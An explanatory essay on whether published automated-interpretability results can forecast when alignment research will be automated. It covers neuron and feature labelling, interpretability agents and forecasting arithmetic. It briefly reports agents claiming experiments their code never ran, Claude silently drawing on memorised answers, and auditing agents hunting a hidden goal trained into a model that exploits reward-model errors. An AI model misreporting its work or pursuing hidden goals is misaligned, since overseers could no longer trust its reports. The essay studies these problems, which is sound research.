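# Can the record of automated interpretability tell us when alignment research will be automated?

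## What does it mean to predict alignment automation from interpretability results?

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to produce or test explanations of what parts of a neural network do. In the best-known early example, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Interpretability mainly helps with the checking. OpenAI presented the 2023 work as part of a plan to automate "the alignment research work itself".

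Since that plan was proposed, language models have gone from describing neurons to running experiments. One might hope to use the published results to predict when models will do alignment research without human researchers. Such a prediction depends on several assumptions, and we need to define some terms before stating them.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns input into output through successive layers of arithmetic. A neuron is a unit in a layer that combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation, which is high for some inputs and low or zero for others. Suppose a neuron in a language model has a high activation whenever the text reaches a full stop. A researcher who observes this knows what activates the neuron, but not what the neuron does. OpenAI suggests that it might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or that it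 might count sentences.

But many neurons respond to several kinds of thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, calls such neurons "polysemantic". Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to a single concept. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that they train on the activations of the large one. Its first layer turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, and its second layer computes a reconstruction *x̂* of *x* from *f*. Training pushes *x̂* towards *x* while keeping most entries of *f* at zero. If it works, each entry of *f* stands for one feature.

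Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and on a picture of the bridge. When the researchers amplified this feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic takes this as evidence that such features shape behaviour and do not merely accompany a topic.

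*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so the label fits only the strongest activations. SAEs also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

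A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a particular task. When a user asks Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answers Austin. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that features for Dallas being in Texas fed into features for Austin being the capital of Texas, which suggests that the model combined the two facts rather than recalling a memorised answer. To check this, the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. Understanding one such circuit took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and automation would save this labour.

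### From a labeller to an agent

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the 2023 method in three steps. First, GPT-4 receives passages of text with a neuron's activations on them and writes an explanation of the neuron. Next, GPT-4 simulates how a neuron that fit the explanation would respond. Finally, a program compares the simulated activations with the real ones and scores the explanation by how closely they match.

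People fixed this procedure in advance. In its basic form, the model labels the neuron in a single pass, without gathering more evidence, though OpenAI got better scores by having GPT-4 think up counterexamples and revise its explanations. The score depends only on predicting activations, so the explanation "fires on full stops" would get the same score whether the network uses the neuron to control capital letters or to count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two tests. The observational test checks whether the neuron activates on all and only the texts that involve the concept, and the intervention test checks whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the network handles the concept.

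An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments on a network and revises its hypotheses from the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one to explain the components of known circuits. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The researchers supply the task, some prompts and the list of components. For each component, the agent reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. It repeats these steps until it settles on an explanation.

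In one kind of experiment, activation patching, the agent replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and observes how the model's answer changes. The agent also writes its own prompts. To test whether one component responded only to verbs of giving, it wrote a sentence in which Sarah talks to somebody instead of giving them something. It used an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component.

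Haklay and colleagues also gave the same language model a fixed batch of experimental outputs and asked for explanations in one pass, which worked about as well as the agent. Autonomy and research quality are evidently separate, so successive systems could do more unaided without discovering more.

More recent agents do more of the work. In *Mechanist* (2026), a person chooses and describes a topic, and a group of agents formulates hypotheses, designs and runs experiments using a library of 32 methods, and checks the evidence.

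### Why interpretability serves as the test case

Alignment research involves several kinds of work. One is training models to behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as measured by public benchmarks. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* notes that much of the daily work is probably ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and debugging code, using computing power and obtaining good data. Other parts are closer to philosophy, because someone has to define a vague worry about an AI system precisely before anyone can test for it.

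Interpretability suits automation better than most other alignment research. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments run entirely on computers, standard toolkits exist, and a researcher can test many claims by intervening on the network, as in the swap of Texas for California. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, chose the field as a test bed for similar reasons, and add that its fairly standard methods make failures easier to isolate.

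*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI system itself. Interpretability also has an advantage for reviewers here, because those who distrust the agent can often evaluate the research directly by rerunning the intervention.

A claim can be testable without having been tested. Tan reports that some agents claimed to have removed components and measured the effect when their code had not done so. He thinks the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

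### The chain of premises

To predict from the record (the published results of automated interpretability since May 2023) when alignment research will be automated, a forecaster needs something like the following.

1. The results measure how well AI systems do interpretability research.
2. Put in order of date, the results form a trend.
3. The trend continues.
4. A known level of performance, the threshold, marks the point at which the research counts as automated.
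5. Success in interpretability carries over to the rest of alignment research.

Whether the results measure research ability depends on what earns a high score, and the same agents can do much better on one measure than another. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart inside a network but fell well short of it at steering the network's behaviour. A trend also requires results in a common unit, and a neuron-labelling score is not obviously in the same unit as agreement with a published account of a circuit.

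OpenAI argued in 2023 that its approach "scales with the pace of AI development", and found that more capable models wrote higher-scoring explanations on average. This is a reason to expect scores to keep improving, but we can't tell from it how fast they will improve or whether they will level off below what research requires.

When alignment research counts as automated depends partly on the threshold we choose. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* uses safe automation at the level of top human experts as its threshold. If the threshold were instead an agent that does most of the work under supervision, the same evidence would support an earlier date.

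Using the date when interpretability is automated to predict when alignment research will be automated requires assuming carry-over, which can be disputed. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging which directions matter. If he is right, AI systems could run every interpretability experiment without easing that bottleneck.

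The argument also requires all five premises to be true. If a forecaster gives the first a probability of 0.8, and each later one 0.8 assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The remaining 0.67 is the probability that the argument fails to support the forecast date, which may still turn out right for other reasons.

### An invented example

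Suppose that each January, testers give interpretability tasks to the best available agent and record its time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon is 1 hour in 2024, 4 hours in 2025 and 16 hours in 2026, so it doubles every six months. Suppose also that everyone agrees to call interpretability research automated once the horizon reaches 512 hours, about three months of full-time work.

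Going from 16 hours to 512 is a factor of 32, or five doublings. At six months each these take 30 months, and the threshold falls in July 2028. The general rule is:

date = date of last measurement + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ latest horizon)

If success in interpretability carries over immediately to the rest of alignment research, then alignment research is automated in July 2028 too. All the uncertainty in this date comes from the inputs to the calculation. With a doubling time of nine months, the date is October 2029. With the original doubling time and a threshold of 2,048 hours, roughly a working year, it is July 2029. If the original inputs are right but the rest of alignment research trails interpretability by two years, it is July 2030.

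### Kinds of forecast

A point date, such as "July 2028", doesn't show how large an error to expect. An interval with a probability does, such as "between September 2027 and October 2029, with 80% probability". Without the percentage, a forecaster can treat almost any outcome as a near miss. A third form is a probability by a given time, such as "40% by the end of 2028". In March 2026, Africa published the claim that AI systems cannot yet replace human judgement about whether a formal question captures the right concern, and that this is "unlikely to change within 18 months". This is a forecast of the third form without the number, and its term ends in September 2027.

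A conditional forecast gives a date or a probability assuming something else is true, such as "if the doubling time stays at six months and the threshold is 512 hours, then July 2028". The invented example is a conditional forecast because it depends on the five premises, although its result looks like a point date. If any premise fails, the forecast can't be tested.

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the outcome is if the conditions fail. Suppose a forecaster gives automation by the end of 2028 a probability of 0.7 if the chain holds and 0.2 if it does not. If the chain has a 0.33 probability of holding, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.67, or a little over 36%. More than a third of that figure comes from the case where the chain fails, and the forecaster has to base the 0.2 on something other than the chain.

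According to the talk on automating alignment, making advanced AI safe may take a lot of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few. Planners therefore care when automated researchers will arrive. A developer who expects them by 2028 can plan to hand them much of that work. If they arrive in 2032, the developer needs more people, or more time before building stronger systems, and has to arrange for either well in advance.

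## What does the 2023–2026 record contain, and can its results be compared?

The first two premises in the chain are that the published results measure research ability and that they form a trend over time. To test them, we can treat the record as a dataset in which each study is a row with a date, a task, the network under study, the model that explains it, a measure, a baseline and a result. A forecaster could fit a trend line to the results if only the date, the explaining model and the result changed between rows. The results would also have to measure what they appear to measure, so we start with how researchers obtained them.

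### Explain, simulate, score

The earliest row is OpenAI's neuron labelling of May 2023, in which GPT-4 explained each neuron and then simulated its activations from the explanation alone. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that OpenAI ran 50,000 passages of text through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and based each explanation on the 20 passages that activated the neuron most. OpenAI scored each explanation by the correlation between the simulated and real activations across the tokens (words or parts of words) of some test passages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

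An explanation's score depends on which passages it is tested on. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activate the neuron, and these scores were higher.

OpenAI also tried a stricter method, ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones:

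ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) ÷ D(mean)

Here D(simulated) is the average change in the network's predictions when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and D(mean) is the average change when the neuron stays at its mean activation. An explanation scores 1 if the replacement leaves the predictions unchanged and 0 if it does no better than the mean. This score takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

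OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons. The "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly, GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

### What high scores missed

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, separates the observational test from the intervention test and applies both to OpenAI's explanations. It samples 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

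In the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on sentences containing them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. Neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their explanations (the precision). The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The explanations covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with neurons at random scored zero, so OpenAI's labels did carry information, but they were wrong far more often than a score of 0.8 suggests.

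Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and that GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false, but the scoring can catch the error only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If a fraction *p* of all passages contain "2001", the probability of that is

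1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

With *p* at one in a thousand, the scoring misses the error about 99.5% of the time.

Among the 300 explanations, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the F1 score was −0.1. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because every explanation in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation that exists across a wider range might not show up in such a narrow one. Still, a forecaster can't use GPT-4's scores to pick out the best explanations within that range.

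For the intervention test, the researchers used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should become 2001. They did the same with groups of neurons, ranking neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to a concept such as numbers, verbs or locations. On most tasks, swapping the top-ranked neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Numbers were an exception, but GPT-4's ranking still did much worse there than a simple ranking by how closely each neuron's activation tracked the relevant words.

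Single neurons may be the wrong thing to explain. Huang and colleagues never found one whose replacement changed the answer in the expected way, so no explanation of a single neuron could have passed. But the simple ranking did identify groups of neurons with strong effects, and GPT-4's explanations mostly did not. OpenAI had warned that even high-scoring explanations were "simply describing a correlation".

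### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Later researchers wanted scoring methods that used less compute, and better units than neurons to explain. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) labelled SAE features in two open-weight models and introduced five scoring methods that use less compute than simulation. One of them, intervention scoring, evaluates explanations of what happens when a researcher changes a feature, and it accounted for features that existing methods missed.

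Two other methods test whether a language model can use an explanation to recognise the feature's activity. In detection, the model reads the explanation and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on them. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, notes that less capable but faster models can give reliable scores with these methods.

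*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores are lower for networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, so its score should be lower if the score measures how well we understand what a network has learned. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with randomised weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to write and grade the explanations.

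For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Fuzzing did produce low scores, close to chance, when the researchers replaced each token's representation with fresh noise every time the token appeared. So fuzzing detects whether a feature responds to anything consistent in the text, which can happen even when the model has learned nothing.

A randomised network's activations still carry information about which word it received. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on only one word, which a language model can easily explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the activity became more spread out in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised networks, it stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. This measure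 therefore distinguishes trained networks from randomised ones, which the explanation score fails to do.

Heap and colleagues cite contrary results. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that explanation scores did distinguish trained from random networks with a single layer, and another group got much more meaningful features from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ from language because useful chess concepts needn't be rare in the data. In their own experiments, the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the Pythia models grew. They also grant that an SAE on a random network may faithfully represent the simple computation the network performs.

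If so, the explanations may be true, but a high average score doesn't show that they describe what the network learned in training. The effect of size is a bigger problem for forecasting, because the score was worst at distinguishing trained from random networks in the largest model tested, and the systems that alignment researchers most want to understand are larger still.

### Agents that choose their experiments

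By 2024 language models had begun to choose their own experiments. MAIA, a "multimodal automated interpretability agent", used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to explain units in networks that process images. In Atkinson and Feucht's description, a user might ask what a neuron responds to, and the agent could then retrieve the images that most activate it, generate new images from a text prompt, edit them and see how the activation changed.

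The developers compared MAIA's explanations with those of MILAN, an older single-step method, and those of people who had the same tools as MAIA. From each explanation, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. Another instance of GPT-4 read each explanation and picked, from the 42 prompts written for all three, the seven most likely and the seven least likely to activate the neuron. A good explanation leads to a large difference in the neuron's real activation between the two sets. In another experiment, on artificial neurons whose behavior was known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to MILAN's and marginally preferred them to the human ones.

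Automated circuit discovery is a separate line of work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes ACDC, a 2023 method from Conmy and colleagues. ACDC removes connections from a network one at a time, tests by intervention whether each matters for a task, and keeps those that do as the circuit. This automates finding the components, but someone still has to explain what they do. Because ACDC doesn't use a language model to write explanations, it falls outside automated interpretability as defined here, although later agents start from the kind of circuit it produces.

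### Circuits that people had already explained

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues built an agent that starts from such circuits. They collected six published analyses, four of them on versions of GPT-2, whose circuits had 8 to 64 components. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, explained each component, and Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's explanations to one in the original paper.

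Haklay and colleagues used three measures:

- the share of component explanations that GPT-5 matched to the right published one;
- the same for the explanations of whole groups;
- the share of components that landed in the right group, which a program can calculate without a judge.

The results are averages over three analyses of each circuit and five groupings of each analysis. Both the agent and the one-pass baseline came fairly close to the published accounts, but neither matched them consistently.

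The researchers then found that agreement with the published answers is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because those answers are not always right. One paper describes a component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently confirm this. When the researchers checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reports this correctly loses marks because its answer differs from the published one.

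The opposite error is also possible. When the researchers gave Claude no experimental results and asked what it knew about the circuit behind the "Mary and John" sentences, it listed specific components by number and gave their functions. It had evidently learned the published result in training, and GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having learned it too. This wasn't apparent from the agent's normal output. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the paper's vocabulary, and its answers contained mistakes even though it had in effect seen the solution. For another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude showed no such recall but could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

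To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They mixed each true result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

If Claude were only reciting from memory, noise would have little effect on its accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially for both systems once α rose above 0.7, so memory can't explain everything. Below that level, accuracy hardly fell, even when original and shuffled results were mixed in equal parts. Claude either could still make out the pattern or filled the gaps from memory, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The test also covered only the one circuit that Claude was known to remember.

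The last measure doesn't use published explanations. If two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the network's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that determine which positions a head reads from, and separately the weights that determine what information it moves, and used the average change in predictions as the distance between the two heads. They gave each grouping a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when components are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups.

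On the five circuits they tested this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-pass baseline between −0.09 and 0.02. Both systems beat the random groupings and mostly scored below the published ones. This measure needs no judge and avoids disputed descriptions, but it does not entirely remove the effect of memory, since a model that remembers which heads a paper grouped together can reproduce the grouping.

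### Circuits with known answers

In their main test, in June 2026, Khan and colleagues avoided published circuits. They left out the "Mary and John" circuit because of Haklay and colleagues' finding about memory. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had built from short programs, for tasks such as counting, sorting and flagging spam words. Each network's program shows what every component does, and there are 163 components across all the networks.

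Their agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention, with up to three rounds per component. It then picks one of five labels, describes the component's role, and says what task the whole circuit performs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of four language models on this measure, it chose the right label 79% of the time. An agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time, because 72 of the 163 components have that label. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it identified the task in 83% of circuits. Its descriptions of components were weaker, and the best average score was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

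Khan and colleagues had two language models grade the descriptions and tasks and kept the lower mark. On a sample that people also graded, agreement between models and people was 0.76 for descriptions and 0.8 for tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is a good result for grading by language models, probably partly because there was a definite right answer. GPT-5 had no such answer when it matched explanations to disputed accounts in Haklay and colleagues' study.

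In a hand-checked sample, the three commercial models had more trouble testing hypotheses than proposing them. The hypotheses they proposed nearly always fitted their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error, compared with 93% for Sonnet 4.6, whose tests were weaker.

Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits, with the same model and no prescribed procedure. It identified the task exactly as often as their own agent, about 77% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. The task scores alone would make the two agents seem equally good at interpretability research.

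The researchers also tested a natural circuit in Meta's Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of its 10 components, and GPT-5.4 explained 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best descriptions on the artificial circuits, got 1 right and 7 wrong. Ten components are too few to rank models with confidence, but Gemini's drop from first place to last is a reason to doubt that scores on small artificial networks carry over to real ones.

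### Audits of whole models

Two other studies have agents investigate a complete model instead of explaining its parts. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks et al., 2025) described an agent that examines a model trained to have a hidden goal. The agent can chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. In the paper's tests under realistic conditions, the agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

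*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a new tool for such audits. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Closeness is measured by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. This fraction rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 during training.

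The descriptions contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check such claims against the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstruction score about doubled. The score can therefore improve without the descriptions becoming more accurate, as with OpenAI's neurons. The two are still somewhat related, since deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the effect was noisy. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details.

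The researchers then gave the tool to an auditing agent and tested the agent on the same hidden-goal problem as in 2025. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Agents with the new tool found the root cause more often than agents without it. In the earlier work, agents with an SAE had succeeded only if the SAE had been given the documents that taught the model its hidden goal. The new tool worked without those documents.

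### The record as a table

| Date and source | Task | Network studied | Explaining model | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, OpenAI | Label neurons | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Correlation of simulated and real activations | Human explanations | Over 1,000 of 307,200 score at least 0.8; GPT-4 worse than humans |
| 2023, Huang and colleagues | Retest 300 top-scoring labels | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | F1 | Random pairing: 0 | 0.56 |
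| 2023, ACDC, as described by Khan and colleagues | Locate circuits | Transformers | None | Effect of removing connections | Search by hand | Finds components, does not explain them |
| 2024, MAIA, as described by Atkinson and Feucht | Explain image neurons | Vision networks and artificial neurons | GPT-4V | Preference of human judges | MILAN; human explanations | Clearly above MILAN, marginally above humans |
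| 2024, Paulo and colleagues | Label SAE features | Two open-weight language models | Language models | Five cheaper scores | Earlier scoring methods | Lower cost; one score covers features that others miss |
| 2025, Heap and colleagues | Label SAE features | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing | Randomised networks | Trained and random overlap in the largest model |
| July 2025, Marks and colleagues | Find a hidden goal | Claude Haiku 3.5 variant | Investigator agent | Share of attempts solved | Single agent: 13% | 42% with pooled agents |
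| March 2026, Haklay and colleagues | Explain circuit components | GPT-2, Pythia-160M, LLaMA-7B | Claude Opus 4.1 | Agreement with published accounts | Same model in one pass | No consistent gain |
| May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Describe activations; find a hidden goal | Claude models | Copies of the network studied; Sonnet 4.6 as auditor | Variance explained; success in the audit | Agents without the tool | 0.6–0.8; better with the tool |
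| June 2026, Khan and colleagues | Explain circuit components | 84 small built networks | Four models, including Sonnet 4.6 | Correct label out of five | Always "mapper": 44% | Up to 79% |

The scores in this table measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. The 0.8 for 2023 is a correlation that a small fraction of neurons reached, the 0.42 for 2025 is the share of audits that succeeded, and the 0.79 for 2026 is the share of labels that were correct. The fall from 0.8 to 0.42 and the rise to 0.79 therefore don't show that the field declined and recovered.

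The results would not be comparable even if they were all converted to percentages, because a score depends on much besides the explaining model's ability, including what is being explained. In 2023 OpenAI also searched GPT-2's activations for directions (combinations of neurons) that were easy to explain. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score in one layer was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for these directions, with no improvement in the explaining model.

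OpenAI's scores rose slowly as the explaining model got bigger and fell sharply as the studied network got bigger. A lab that applies each new model to the newest network could therefore see its scores fall while its explanations of any given network got better. Scores also depend on the model that simulates neurons to grade the explanations. Larger models simulated neurons more accurately, and a better simulator can raise the score of an explanation that hasn't changed.

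Whether a machine beats people at interpretability evidently depends on the people, the task and the scoring, so human performance isn't a fixed standard for measuring progress. GPT-4 fell short of people in 2023, and MAIA slightly surpassed them in 2024. But another 2023 method, SASC, used the older GPT-3 to explain features of the language model BERT, and its explanations scored higher than human ones.

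### Which results can be compared

Some pairs of rows have more columns in common. The first two rows cover the same explanations of the same network, tested in different ways. Explanations that scored 0.8 or more on one test had an average F1 of 0.56 on the other. Because only the test changed, this gap shows how much the results depend on the measure and is not evidence about progress.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with the one-pass baseline using the same model, circuits and measures. Autonomy did not consistently improve agreement with published accounts. That might be because the agent's extra experiments were of little use, or because the measure does not reflect what they added.

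In the auditing study, running more copies of the agent and pooling their findings raised the success rate on the same problem from 13% to 42%, or about 1.7 doublings. If the two figures had come from different years, a forecaster might have attributed the increase to better models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their May 2026 results are "not directly comparable" with those of July 2025. The two studies seem the best pair for measuring a trend, since they use the same hidden-goal model and are ten months apart, but the later one used a different auditing model and different software around it. Its agents can be compared with and without the new tool. That comparison measures the value of the tool, which is a human contribution because people designed it.

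The studies by Haklay and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues are also similar, since in both an agent explains the components of a circuit that someone else has located. But the two studies, from March and June 2026, used different networks, language models and definitions of a correct answer, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to three months of progress.

The four models in Khan and colleagues' test did face the same circuits. Qwen3 Coder, a much smaller open model, identified the task in 25% of them, compared with 63% to 83% for the three commercial models. Together with OpenAI's finding about larger explaining models, this supports the view that more capable models do better at such work. But the test compared models at only one point in time, so it doesn't show how much they improve per year.

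A real time series would require running the same test on successive models. AuditBench, which Anthropic released in 2026, could be used for this. It consists of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, and Anthropic says the lack of a standard testbed had held back work on which tools and agent designs are best. Rerunning the 2023 neuron test on current models would give a longer series. But OpenAI published all its explanations, and newer models may have learned them in training, as Claude learned the "Mary and John" circuit. The same could happen with any test whose answers are online.

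### A direction without a rate

A defender of the forecast can accept all this and reply that uneven measures may still show a direction. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote labels within a procedure that people had set. In 2024, an agent chose its experiments from a set of tools. By 2026, agents were writing their own code, intervening on networks and revising hypotheses that failed. The later systems attempt more than the earlier ones did, and we can see that without a common unit.

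An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers followed up this clue and found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Nobody could have learned this from the neuron labels of 2023. But because people did the follow-up work, the case is better evidence of a useful tool than of an automated researcher.

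The reply seems right about what the systems attempt, but its claim about how well they do it has weaker support. The agent of March 2026 did not consistently outperform a single pass, and Claude Code could match a more careful agent while often skipping the experiments. The best evidence that quality is rising comes from comparisons within single studies, where stronger models generally beat weaker ones on the same test.

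Even if we grant the direction, an ordering doesn't supply the doubling time that the invented example in the previous section needed. Suppose two forecasters assign numbers to the three stages just described. One chooses 1, 2 and 3, and the other chooses 1, 10 and 1,000. Both scales respect the order, and the record gives no reason to prefer either. But the first forecaster will see steady progress and the second will see sharp acceleration, so they will expect any further stage at very different dates.

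## How precise can a date drawn from three years of results be?

The interpretability results of 2023 to 2026 lack a common scale, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them. To estimate a date, a forecaster can take a doubling time from another measure of AI progress, or wait until enough comparable interpretability results exist to fit a line. Both approaches use the same formula, and we can calculate how far an error in each input moves the date.

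### What an error in each input does

The date formula from the first section follows from steady doubling. If the time horizon is *h₀* at time *t₀* and doubles every *D* days, then at time *t* it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀) ÷ D)

Setting this equal to the threshold *T* and solving for *t* gives

t = t₀ + D × log₂(T ÷ h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. If the measured level is *b* times the true one, the forecaster leaves out log₂(*b*) doublings, and the forecast date is too early by *D* × log₂(*b*). With a doubling time of six months, measuring a 4-hour horizon as 16 hours makes the forecast a year too early. Setting the threshold too low by the same factor has the same effect.

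Such mistakes affect the date fairly little because it depends on a logarithm, so even a fourfold error shifts it by only two doublings. An error in the doubling time, however, recurs in every doubling. If *D* is wrong by a month, the date is wrong by five months when five doublings remain and by ten months when ten remain.

### A forecast published in 2025

Jacob Pfau, of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, published a forecast of this kind, *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, on 21 March 2025. He argues that developers can automate interpretability research by training AI systems to do it. One system would invent methods for analysing a network, and a second would apply them to prediction tasks the first had never seen. The first would earn a reward when its methods let the second make better predictions or use less computation.

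Pfau expects open-ended interpretability research, which includes developing new paradigms, to require time horizons of 40 to 1,000 hours. He assumes that time horizons double every 100 to 250 days, and estimates a 66% probability that automation will arrive between 2027 and 2030.

The doubling time comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its method. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has a model attempt each task several times. It assumes that the model's probability of success on a task of length *t* is

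p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

and finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results. The probability is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

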